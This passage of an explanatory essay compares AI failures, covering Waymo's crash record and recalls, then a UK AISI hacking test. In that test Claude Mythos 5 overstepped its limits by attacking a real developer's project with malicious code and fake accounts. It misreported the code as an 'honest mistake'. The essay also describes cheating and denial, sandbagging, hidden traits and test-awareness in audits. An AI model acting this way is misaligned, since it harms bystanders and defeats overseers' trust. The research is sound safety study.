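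The missed storms look stranger if FourCastNet is compared with a trained meteorologist, as its skill at forecasting tracks and everyday weather suggests it should be. A meteorologist knows that stronger storms are possible and would not expect one to weaken just because it had passed a familiar level. The broken balance between wind and pressure is stranger still, since it also appears in the version that was trained on strong storms and forecast them fairly well. The missed storms are at most a borderline case of alien failure, while the impossible winds are a clearer one, closer to the overlapping atoms in the protein predictions.

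## Driverless cars: fewer crashes, unfamiliar mistakes

Driverless cars make mistakes on public roads, where passengers, police and other drivers can see them. Waymo, a robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, also publishes how far its cars drive without a person at the wheel. Its American competitors do not, so Waymo's crash rate is the easiest to compare with that of human drivers.

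### The safety record

Waymo reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. It calculates that they had 82% fewer injury crashes than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. Waymo's cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers, or about 180 crashes instead of more than 1,000. They also had 95% fewer crashes that killed or seriously injured someone. The figures include crashes that other drivers caused.

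On this measure, the cars are superhuman compared with the average driver on the same streets. That average includes people who drive drunk, tired or distracted. Waymo can't calculate the same figure for sober, attentive drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive. Its cars have also driven too few miles for it to report on fatal crashes separately.

Waymo calculates the human crash rate from police crash records and estimates of the miles people drive in the counties where it operates. It counts only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways, where its own cars have driven relatively little. About 32% of injury crashes are never reported to police, according to a federal estimate, so Waymo raises the human rate to account for them. Without this correction, the reduction would still be about three quarters. Waymo also gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most, since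 crashes are more common in dense parts of a city. It lacks the data to adjust for time of day.

Waymo also counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes. If two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there is one crash in 200 miles of driving, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. A driverless car usually collides with someone else's vehicle, so its record is like that of one of the two drivers. If crashes were counted for human drivers but crashed vehicles were counted for Waymo, human drivers would look almost twice as safe as they are.

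The size of the improvement depends on the type of crash.

| Type of injury crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles colliding at an intersection | 404 | 15 |
| Vehicle hitting a pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 |

The improvement is smallest for rear-end crashes, perhaps because a car can do little about a driver who hits it from behind.

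The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that American insurers fund, reached a similar result with its own method. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) analyzed the crash reports that companies sent to the federal government from 2021 to 2024. Companies had to report even trivial scrapes, so the researchers kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo had 64 such crashes over about 50 million driverless miles, which was 68% fewer per mile than human drivers had in the same places. It had 81% fewer injury crashes.

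Waymo's overall crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco. It was 4% higher in Austin, though from a small sample. The comparison also required some judgement about which crashes people would have reported. IIHS's president, David Harkey, accepts that the cars are safer "on a limited scale" but thinks the federal data are too poor to monitor a large expansion. Companies must report crashes but not miles driven, which are needed to calculate a crash rate.

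### Driving past stopped school buses

Texas drivers must stop for a school bus flashing its red lights and stay stopped. In autumn 2025, Waymo cars in Austin repeatedly failed to do so. The school district had videos of 20 illegal passes since the first week of classes in August, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo to file voluntary software recall*.

Waymo described the cause in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator. Waymo's software has features that keep its cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. According to the filing, these features caused the problem only after a 20 August software release changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. A car would stop for a school bus, wrongly register that it was in the bus's way, and drive on to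 clear the path.

Waymo's own monitoring found the first known case, on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 miles per hour and then passed a bus. In October, engineers looking into a rise in such events identified the fault. Waymo sent a repair to all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November. It knows of 12 traffic citations related to the fault and no collisions.

NHTSA began investigating on 17 October after a media report about a single car (NHTSA, *Information Request ID PE25013-1*, 2025). The district's videos then gave some idea of how often the problem occurred. The district wanted Waymo to stop driving near schools at pick-up and drop-off times until it had solved the problem (Axios, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025). Tanya Topka, who runs NHTSA's defect investigations, asked Waymo whether it had stopped driving near schools at those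 times, whether it had a fix, and whether it planned a recall.

On 2 December, Waymo decided to issue a recall, two weeks after the repair had reached every car. Owners usually have to bring their cars in for a recall, but Waymo owns its whole fleet and can update it remotely. The recall led to no further repairs, but it put the fault, its cause and the dates on public record.

The repair did not end the illegal passes, and the district reported more in January 2026. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, describes one of them. On 12 January, a Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up children. The car sent a human assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant wrongly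 answered "No", and the car drove past the bus.

With the new software, the car stayed where it was until a person gave it the wrong answer, so it did not repeat the old mistake. But asking a person introduced another way to fail. The NTSB is still investigating, and it is unclear whether the August release explains all the earlier passes, because the district's count begins in August and most cars did not receive the release until mid-September.

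### Stopping at dark traffic signals

In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco turned off traffic signals, and Waymo cars stopped at them. According to eWeek's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall*, the cars had to come off the road because they could not operate without working signals.

These cars were too cautious, whereas those in Austin had moved when they should have waited. Stopping is usually the safer mistake, but a stationary car can block a junction when emergency crews need to get through. Taking the cars off the road cleared the streets but did not improve how the software handles unlit traffic lights.

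### Driving into closed freeway lanes

Waymo has had to correct its cars' handling of freeway construction several times. Another recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), describes the early events. On 11 April 2026, a Waymo car in Phoenix drove past signs for a closed ramp and into a construction zone, and five more such entries followed on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars get information about closures and respond to them.

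On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a couple whose Waymo drove through a construction zone at dangerous speed that month with police in pursuit. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day. It found that the software had failed to recognise the construction zones, had given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both.

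On 16 June, Waymo began installing new software meant to recognise construction zones better, give them more priority and slow the car down whenever it might be in one. The company returned to freeways on 25 June, and every driverless car had the update by 29 June, 11 weeks after the first entry in Phoenix.

The improvement did not last. Eight more incidents with closed lanes occurred between 1 October and 6 November, according to a later recall filing summarised in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). Waymo changed the software again on 6 November, but on 9 November three cars drove into lanes closed off with cones.

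California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) gives a different date for what may be the same event. It says three cars entered a construction closure on US Route 101 on 5 November, according to the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). If both dates are right, two such events occurred, one before the software change and one after.

In the incident that drew the most attention, police had formed a rolling roadblock, in which patrol cars hold back the vehicles behind them. A Waymo tried to get past and briefly drove onto the shoulder before police blocked its way. A video spread widely online.

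On 11 November, the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from California freeways, both in commercial service and in driverless tests (MyNewsLA, *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA*, 2026). The department found that the cars were "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering construction zones where people were working. By 17 November, Waymo had stopped freeway trips in all five areas that had them, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026). Its cars continued to drive on other roads.

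Waymo filed two recalls on 19 November, one for how its cars handle closed freeway lanes and one for intersections where a person is directing traffic. At those intersections, cars had failed to stay stopped when police signalled by hand. Both recalls appear to cover the whole fleet of 4,488 cars. Rivers reports that Waymo had fixed the intersection problem with software before filing but was still working on the closed-lane problem on 30 November. Its remedy so far was to keep the cars off freeways.

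Waymo had used a similar stopgap for flooded roads. On faster roads, its cars might slow for a flooded lane but not stop, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). By 20 April, Waymo had updated its maps and tightened the weather limits on where the cars could drive, but NHTSA recorded in its acknowledgement of the recall that a permanent remedy was still in development.

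### One fault in every car

When a human driver misreads a row of cones, the next driver will probably read them correctly. Waymo's cars run the same software, so whatever misleads one is likely to mislead the next. This is probably why five entries happened in Phoenix on one day and seven in the Bay Area on another. In its filings for the school-bus and spring construction recalls, Waymo said 100% of the recalled cars had the defect.

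A fleet also encounters unusual situations far more often than any one person does. Waymo (2026) equates 220 million miles with more than 250 human lifetimes of driving, or somewhat under a million miles per lifetime. By Waymo's 170-million-mile update, its cars were driving over 4 million miles a week. An event that occurs once in a million miles might happen to a person about once in a lifetime but to the fleet about four times a week. If the software handles the event badly, it will probably do so each time until someone changes the software.

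The shared software also makes mistakes much faster to fix. Waymo installed its school-bus fix in every affected car in 12 days, whereas nobody can copy what one driver learns from a traffic ticket into thousands of others. Waymo can also withdraw all its cars from a kind of road almost at once, as it did with freeways.

But an update can spread a new fault just as quickly. The school-bus problem came from a release that changed how the cars predict other road users' behaviour. A repair can also be too narrow. As with KataGo's training on ring positions, the June update may have dealt with the closures Waymo had already seen without teaching the cars to recognise closures in general. Waymo's filings do not give enough detail to confirm this, and the autumn failures could have had another cause.

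### Which mistakes a person might make

Human drivers break many of the same rules. In the January school-bus incident, five other vehicles passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo did. The Waymo had stopped and requested help, and a human mistake then sent it past the bus. People also miss signs for closed ramps, drive into floodwater and hesitate at traffic lights that are out.

The fairer comparison is with a person who drives as safely as Waymo's record suggests its cars do. Such a person might overlook a school bus in heavy traffic, but once they had stopped for one, they would almost never drive past its flashing lights to get out of its way. The autumn 2025 fault is therefore a good candidate for an alien failure, although from outside the car it looks like an ordinary traffic offence.

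Driving between cones into a closed lane is alien for similar reasons. A confused or drunk driver might do it, but a careful one would notice the cones and slow down. Missing a single ramp sign is much less strange, though five such misses in one day are stranger, because careful drivers rarely all make the same mistake.

The attempt to pass the police is harder to classify. Impatient people use the shoulder to get around traffic, but they usually know they are breaking the law. A careful driver who saw patrol cars holding everyone back would stay behind them even without knowing the reason. The Waymo may not have recognised the roadblock, in which case it made a mistake few licensed drivers would make.

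A dark traffic signal can briefly confuse anyone, but drivers learn to treat it as a stop sign, and most would soon follow the car in front. A driver who handles working signals so well would not usually stay there until someone removed the car.

### Why the injury rate did not reveal the failures

Waymo's reduction in injury crashes was 82% in each of its updates at 170 million, 220 million and 271 million miles. Over the same updates, the reduction in crashes with serious or fatal injuries rose from 92% to 94% and then 95%. The last two updates run to March and June 2026, and the construction-zone entries in Phoenix and the Bay Area happened between those dates.

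These failures could affect the comparison only if they led to a crash. Waymo reports no collisions from the school-bus fault or from the closed-lane incidents in the autumn. A crash in a closed freeway lane might not have counted, because the comparison covers only surface streets.

Most of the improvement comes from avoiding common kinds of crashes, especially at intersections. Some of these happen because drivers are drunk, drowsy or looking at a phone, problems that software doesn't have. Preventing hundreds of ordinary crashes lowers the total far more than a few new errors raise it, even if they are errors no careful driver would make.

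Waymo's software may also be less likely than a distracted person to injure someone when it breaks a traffic rule. In its school-bus filing, Waymo points out that the sensors for detecting and avoiding people kept working while the cars drove past the buses. That may have reduced the risk, but there were too few passes for the absence of collisions to show by how much.

If each of the 12 passes that led to citations had injured a child, Waymo's 82% reduction in the injury rate would have fallen only to about 81%.

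## An AI agent that attacked a real software project

In July 2026, an AI agent attacked a stranger's software project during a security test. An AI agent is a language model that works through a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser. This one ran on Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only to invited organisations, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. When researchers later replayed the attack, Mythos 5 continued it even when its notes described the situation correctly, unlike Waymo's cars, which drove past school buses because their software misjudged the situation.

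### A test on the open internet

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, was measuring how well models can hack. UK AISI's *Incident Report* explains that each agent had to find a protected piece of data, called a flag, in a simulated computer network. Seven models made 122 attempts in total. The testers had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking. The instructions did not forbid deceiving people or using the open internet.

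In ten of the attempts, an agent acted against real people or organisations outside the test. Mythos 5 did this in nine of its 43 attempts, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did it in the other one.

XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes the worst case. After failing with the permitted methods, Mythos 5 concluded, without checking properly, that the simulated network used software from a public code-sharing site. It chose a project there whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test, submitted a change containing malicious code, and used fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. When an outside developer warned that the code was malicious, Mythos 5 called the problem an "honest mistake", pretended to correct it and tried to add the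 code again. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026) quotes Anthropic calling this "a severe form of dishonesty".

On 28 July, UK AISI's security staff noticed through general network monitoring that data was leaving a test machine over an anonymity network. The attack had begun up to three days earlier, but nobody had been watching the agents as they worked. Staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert. A human maintainer had rejected the code, and UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. It has since restricted internet access in its tests.

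### Replaying the moment before the attack

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues at UK AISI, 2026) tested what would have made the model stop. Long tasks produce more text than a model can take in at once, so the model periodically summarises its work and continues from the summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and edited it to change what the model had apparently learned, while keeping the rest of the situation the same.

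They first removed wording that made real people sound simulated, such as "personas". Then they wrote 16 clarifications, including statements that the model was on the live internet, that the maintainer was not an authorised target, and that the attack would affect real people. One was even that the attack would not lead to the flag.

Järviniemi and colleagues added the clarifications in random sets of 0, 2, 4 and so on up to 16. They ran each model 25 times with each number of clarifications, or 225 times per model. The results show how behaviour changed as the evidence increased, but not which piece of evidence mattered most, because the researchers didn't change one fact at a time.

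In each run, the model resumed the task for up to 50 turns. A simulator without internet access generated realistic results for the model's actions, so nobody could get hurt. Another model, Claude Opus 5, then judged whether the attack had continued, counting preparations as well as attempts. Separately, the researchers gave the tested model the same edited summaries and asked whether continuing would harm a real person and whether continuing was within the scope of the test.

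### The answers changed but the behaviour did not

With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 correctly answered more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, and it did so more often as clarifications were added. But its attack rate did not fall, and with all 16 clarifications it continued the attack in every run.

The researchers then added a section that ordered the model not to attack the maintainer and to undo what it had already done. This direct order greatly reduced the attacks, whereas giving the model facts had not reduced them at all. Mythos 5 still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

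Other models showed the same gap. Six of the seven that the researchers compared often attacked under conditions in which they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of a gap in only three models: Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

Mythos 5 may have been wrong about the maintainer in July, but the replays suggest that correcting the mistake would not have stopped the attacks. The new information changed the model's answers, but the attacks continued. A person who breaks a rule out of ignorance will usually stop after learning the rule. Asking the model about the rules of the test would have missed the problem, just as asking for a definition misses Potemkin understanding. In a similar failure, Tsiokos's small networks calculated a total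 correctly but had no connection that fed it into their predictions.

The replay may exaggerate the gap because the edited summary still listed the attack among the model's own next steps. The clarifications therefore contradicted a plan that was already in the summary. A careful person who found such a contradiction in their notes would stop to resolve it. In one of the three runs in which Mythos 5 disobeyed the order, the model discussed the contradictory statements in its reasoning but attacked anyway.

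### Did it think the maintainer was part of the test?

In August, UK AISI could not say how far the agent had believed it was in a fictional scenario. That belief would have been plausible, because hacking exercises can include invented people. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other cases in which Claude models got into real organisations' systems. In those tests, the instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the model to the internet. UK AISI's instructions did not describe the test as a simulation without internet access.

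Mythos 5 also gave poor reasons for the belief. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of invalid argument that models used when asked whether the maintainer was real, and all 15 favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. The most common, which appeared in 90% of Mythos 5's answers, was that the project contained an instruction file for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers use such assistants. In 12% of its answers, Mythos 5 treated a 2026 date as a sign that the environment was artificial, even though Anthropic had released the model in June 2026.

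In the 25 runs with all 16 clarifications, the researchers questioned Mythos 5 after every turn. As the attack went on, it answered more often that the maintainer was simulated and that the attack would help with its task. Opus 5 reviewed what Mythos 5 had seen during those runs. It judged that the evidence counted against any link between the maintainer and the test in 18 runs, supported a link in one, and made no difference in the other six.

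Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" because the model's conclusions seem to depend on what would let it continue. Mythos 5 used invalid arguments more often than less capable Anthropic models did, so lack of ability probably isn't the cause. The model's belief that it was in a test may have contributed to the original attack, but in the replays this belief looks more like an excuse than a cause.

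### Pressure to finish and training that rewards finishing

The task was hard, and errors in the instructions sometimes made it harder by forbidding the intended solution. According to XenoSpectrum, Mythos 5 tried that solution anyway in seven of its ten runs with these faulty instructions. But UK AISI points out that agents also attacked outsiders in some runs where the instructions were sound. Pressure to find the flag is also a poor explanation for the replays with all 16 clarifications, because the model wrote in its notes that the attack would not lead to the flag.

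Training could explain why a model would persist anyway. Developers train agents partly by rewarding them for completing tasks. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that this may favour models that accept a false conclusion whenever acting on it helps to finish the job. If so, the same training would produce both the persistence and the bad arguments. Other tests suggest that this tendency to put finishing first is widespread. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that UK AISI tested five leading models for cheating on hacking tasks, and that all five cheated and most denied it when asked.

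This is the most complete of the three explanations, but the evidence for it is indirect. The researchers had no access to details of how Anthropic trained the model. A proper test would compare models trained with different rewards.

### Whether a person would do the same

Neither the attack nor the gap between the agent's words and actions is alien in itself. People often act against their stated judgment. Smokers say that smoking is bad for them, and employees cut corners that they would condemn in somebody else. People also convince themselves that what they are already doing is harmless. Human criminals were using fake identities to win trust long before language models existed.

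The fairer comparison is with a security professional who could plan such an attack and would say, if asked, that the target was a bystander. Such a person might attack the wrong target by mistake but would almost always stop on finding out. One who carried on would usually have something to gain, such as money or revenge. Mythos 5 was looking for a flag in an exercise, and it carried on in all 25 runs, which is hard to imagine 25 competent professionals doing.

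The two halves of the comparison also measure different things. A person who says that an act would hurt a stranger remembers saying so, but the researchers questioned Mythos 5 separately from the task, so the attacking runs did not contain its answers. Depending on the model, 43% to 89% of the attacking runs included no explicit reasoning about real-world harm. In those runs, the model may never have made a judgment about harm, rather than making one and overriding it. In other runs, the model considered harm, but this had little effect. In one, Mythos 5 wrote in its reasoning that a real user was active in a discussion it planned to target, then dismissed the worry because the discussion was "presumably staged".

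The failure is therefore a good candidate for an alien failure, but a less certain one than KataGo's blindness to rings. Any decent Go player can show that the ring was easy to save, but nobody has given human security testers the same replay.

### Why newer models are hard to judge

Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 other simulated hacking challenges to see whether the July attack was a one-off. Each model made between 200 and 500 attempts. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the main reason stated in its written reasoning when it did not.

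| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | harmful or out of scope |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | harmful or out of scope |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | harmful or out of scope |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | harmful or out of scope |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | harmful or out of scope |
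| GPT-5.5 | 0% | practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5's zero is less reassuring than Opus 5.5's, because GPT-5.5 might attack if the obstacles were smaller. The figure for Opus 4.8 is probably too low, since most of its runs hit a length limit and ended early. Even so, the gap between Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 is striking, because Anthropic had found the two "roughly comparable" in its own behavioural tests.

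Anthropic's models released after Mythos 5 attacked far less often, but the attack rate of OpenAI's models rose from 0% for GPT-5.5 to 32% for GPT-6 Astra. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning included a correct statement that the results of its actions were fabricated. It may have attacked more freely because it treated nothing as real, so its rate could be lower in a real setting.

The newer Anthropic models raise the opposite problem. They often remarked that they might be in a test of their alignment (whether they behave as their developers intend), while Mythos 5 did so in only 2% of runs. A model's behavior when it suspects such a test is weak evidence of how it behaves otherwise. Suppose a model attacked in 60% of runs when it did not suspect a test and never when it did. If it suspected one in 95% of runs, its measured attack rate would be only 3%, although it would be as dangerous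 as Mythos 5 whenever it did not suspect a test.

Excluding the runs with such remarks would not fully solve this. When the researchers asked Mythos 5 afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified an alignment test in 45% of its answers, so a model can apparently recognise a test without mentioning it, or work it out only when asked. The problem also occurs outside UK AISI's scenarios. In about 29% of transcripts from Anthropic's main set of behavioural tests, an earlier model, Mythos Preview, privately considered that it might be in a test, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*.

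Anthropic thinks better training may have contributed to the improvement, as XenoSpectrum reports, while UK AISI says it cannot separate better training from greater awareness of being tested. UK AISI's scenarios showed a fall from 60% to 0.3%, but the improvement was much smaller in a separate simulation by Anthropic. There, severely harmful actions fell from roughly 80% of runs with Mythos 5 to about 30% with Mythos 5.1, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*.

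Models also suspect a simulation when there isn't one. Järviniemi and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that models voiced this suspicion in 0.76% of the company's internal use of them for real work. They recommend that testers treat a harmful action as evidence of a fault even when the model describes the target as simulated in its reasoning, because Mythos 5 described a real person as simulated.

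## What the cases have in common and which methods found the failures

The table lists the main failure in each field and how it came to light.

| System | Strength | Failure | Who found it, and how | Access needed | Can people explain it? | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo (Go) | Beats the best professionals | Lets opponents capture large rings of stones | Researchers, by training an opponent against it | A copy to play and query | They can see the mistake and repeat the attack, but the cause is uncertain | Training stops known attacks; new ones still worked on the 2024 networks |
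| Image classifiers | Match or beat people at sorting photographs | Change their answer after alterations people barely see | Researchers, by computer search | The network or a similar one | Largely | Partial, with some loss of ordinary accuracy |
| Leela Chess Zero | Plays better than any grandmaster | Scores equivalent positions differently | Researchers, with consistency checks | Its evaluations | The contradiction, but not its cause | More search makes it rarer |
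| Language models | Solve research-level mathematics | Miscount objects in clear pictures | Users, then researchers asking many similar questions | Answers only | The mistake, but not its cause | The best new models fail less often |
| AlphaFold 3 and similar models | Place drug molecules better than physics-based programs | Leave a molecule in a pocket that can no longer hold it | Researchers, by altering the pocket | A copy to run on altered inputs | Largely | None shown |
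| AI weather models | Forecast ordinary weather better than physics-based models | Miss storms stronger than any in training | Researchers, by retraining one model without strong storms | Training data and code | Largely | Unknown for storms beyond the training data |
| Waymo's cars | Have 82% fewer injury crashes than average drivers | Passed stopped school buses and entered closed lanes | Waymo's monitoring, a school district's videos, police and passengers | None | The bus fault, from Waymo's account | Software fixed the bus fault, though other passes followed; closed lanes remained unsolved on 30 November 2026 |
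| Claude Mythos 5 | Skilled at hacking (no human comparison) | Attacked a stranger's software project, and continued in replays that gave it the facts | UK AISI, through network monitoring and then replays | Activity records and the model | Partly | Later Claude models attacked less but often suspected a test |

### Causes

Some networks rely on cues that people ignore, such as faint patterns in photographs, the hospital's mark on the pneumonia X-rays or, apparently, the pocket that a molecule usually occupies. These networks work well until the cue no longer occurs together with what people care about.

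Other failures occur in situations that were missing from training. The best evidence comes from the weather model FourCastNet, because researchers deliberately removed strong storms from its training data. In other cases, researchers have had to infer what was missing or rare, such as large rings in KataGo's self-play. The rarity of these rings explains how KataGo's flaw arose better than it explains why the flaw survived training against ring attacks.

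These two causes overlap, because a misleading pattern survives training only if few examples contradict it. If the X-rays had come from hundreds of hospitals with similar rates of pneumonia, the hospital's mark would not have helped predict the disease. But the two causes need different repairs. Adding examples of a missing situation should help, as training on strong storms in one ocean helped FourCastNet forecast those in another. To correct a misleading pattern, developers need examples in which it gives the wrong answer, because more examples from the usual source will only reinforce it.

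Training also rewards results without checking how a system reached them. Every network in the table learned from some score for its outputs, so this cause is too broad to explain much. It explains more about Mythos 5, which may have learned to accept any reasoning that let it finish a task, though nobody has tested this directly. The small networks that Tsiokos trained give clearer evidence of the general effect, because rewarding only their predictions destroyed most of their ability to calculate totals.

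Several failures fit none of these causes well. The school-bus fault in Waymo's cars came from a software update, and a similar fault could occur in a program that doesn't use machine learning. Most of Stockfish's contradictions in shallow search come from the order in which it examines moves. Even the version of FourCastNet trained on strong storms predicted impossible winds. Nobody knows why 15 of 18 language models failed one version of a spatial puzzle but mostly solved the other three.

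### What each method can find

| Method | What it can find | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Trained adversary or computer search | Failures nobody has imagined, even if ordinary use almost never produces them | Failures on kinds of input it doesn't try, and how often a failure occurs in ordinary use |
| Consistency check | Errors on questions that nobody can answer | Errors that agree with one another, and which of two conflicting answers is wrong |
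| Changed cause | Models that ignore something important | Effects that the tester's theory gets wrong or doesn't cover |
| Repeated, nearly identical questions | Unsteady answers and narrow gaps in ability | Failures on kinds of question the testers left out |
| Incident report | Failures in real conditions, including unexpected ones | Failures that nobody notices, and often the cause |
| Replay | Whether different information or orders would have changed an action | Behaviour in situations that have not yet arisen |

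Most of these methods require testers to suspect something first. For a consistency check, they need to know how the answers should relate, and for a changed-cause test, they need a theory of what should happen. Trained adversaries and incident reports don't require a prior suspicion, and they uncovered two failures that nobody had predicted, the ring attack and the attack by Mythos 5. When UK AISI reviewed its runs after that attack, it unexpectedly found that one agent had left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and that later agents had found and used the accounts it left behind.

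An adversary's search still finds only the failures its training leads it to. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) points out that such searches may find a failure too rare to matter in practice, or miss a common one because they try the wrong kind of input or stop too soon. The attacks on KataGo illustrate the second problem. The original adversary learned to use rings, and only a new training run, started from one of that adversary's early snapshots, discovered the gift attack.

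The methods work better together. An adversary exposed KataGo's trouble with rings, and a consistency check then confirmed the trigger. Network monitoring exposed the attack by Mythos 5, and replays then tested possible causes. Testers can catch a mistake that a model makes every time by repeating questions, but only if they know the right answer. Consistency checks don't require the answer, but they miss mistakes that never vary.

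### Blind audits

None of these methods shows how many failures it has missed. A blind audit can, because the organisers themselves train a model to have a hidden trait, then give the model to investigators who don't know what the trait is. In 2025, Marks and colleagues did this with a model trained to exploit flaws in how its developers score answers, and to conceal that aim. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four teams discovered it.

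People can take part in such an audit only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI investigator, which can start afresh each time. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. Each had one of 14 traits, such as flattering users, giving Anthropic researchers only positive feedback, or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They taught each trait through either example conversations or documents describing it, and used either a weaker or a stronger method to train the model not to confess (14 × 2 × 2 = 56).

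The investigator, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned a model and then made ten guesses about its trait, and a run counted as a success if any guess was right. Using conversation alone, it succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The most useful extra tool, which used another model to write many varied passages for the target to continue, raised the success rate to 58.0%. On the hardest models, which had learned from conversations and had the stronger training against confession, success averaged only 22.2% across the tools. Failing to find a trait in an audit like this is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't have one.

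False positives can also mislead investigators. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a team tried to identify which of five models were hiding their abilities. It got only one right at first and two after it received more tools, partly because it suspected models that weren't hiding anything.

Interpretability tools, which examine a network's internal activity, helped in some of the audits by Sheshadri and colleagues. Five of these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models taught from documents with the weaker training against confession. They made almost no difference on the corresponding models taught from conversations. On models with the stronger training against confession, they lowered the average success rate by nearly four percentage points.

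One model was sceptical of proposals to regulate AI. The investigator identified this trait in 1 of 16 runs through conversation alone, and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's activity into features that people can often label. Some of the features concerned AI governance, so the investigator asked about AI laws and noticed the bias. But two tools that needed no access to the network's internals led to success in 15 of 16 runs.

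A relevant clue was not always enough to identify a failure or its cause. Another model faked solutions to impossible programming problems by writing in the answers the tests expected. The sparse autoencoder found features related to the format of such problems, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the trait. Interpretability also helped only partly with KataGo. Comparisons of internal activity showed where the error was strongest but did not establish its cause.

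Planted traits may also be easier to find than accidental ones. Sheshadri and colleagues note that training a model on one narrow behaviour changes a small, recognisable part of its internal activity. A fault that develops during ordinary training might change that activity in a less recognisable way.

### Audits by other language models

Anthropic released Petri, a free tool for automated audits, in October 2025. A researcher writes a short description of a scenario. An "auditor" model then acts it out with the model under test, playing the user and simulating the results of any tool calls. A "judge" model scores the transcript for behaviour such as deception. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every new Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic later handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that people would see the results as neutral.

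Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) ran each model through 181 scenarios with two different auditors, producing 362 transcripts per model, and had three models judge every transcript. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, both now superseded, did best overall. Grok 4, from xAI, stood out for taking actions nobody had requested and then misrepresenting them when questioned. The scores are useful mainly for comparing models, because absolute rates depend on how many scenarios encourage misbehavior.

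Models also sometimes recognise that Petri is testing them. To make this less common, Anthropic rewrote the scenarios and added a filter that makes the auditor redo implausible actions. With both changes, the rate at which Claude models showed awareness of being tested fell by a median of 47.3%. But some models then took fewer unrequested actions, apparently because they overlooked opportunities to misbehave that had become less obvious. A lower score can therefore mean that a model behaved well or that it missed the opportunity.

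The same uncertainty applies to UK AISI's finding that neither Claude Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7 spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research. The institute could not rule out that the models behaved differently because they recognised the test, and it tried only a limited number of scenarios.

Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested Petri in a blind audit, reported in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. They trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic and compared them with two that had no such training. Petri generated about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 scenarios. A researcher who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits then had two hours to review the results, and identified all five models correctly.

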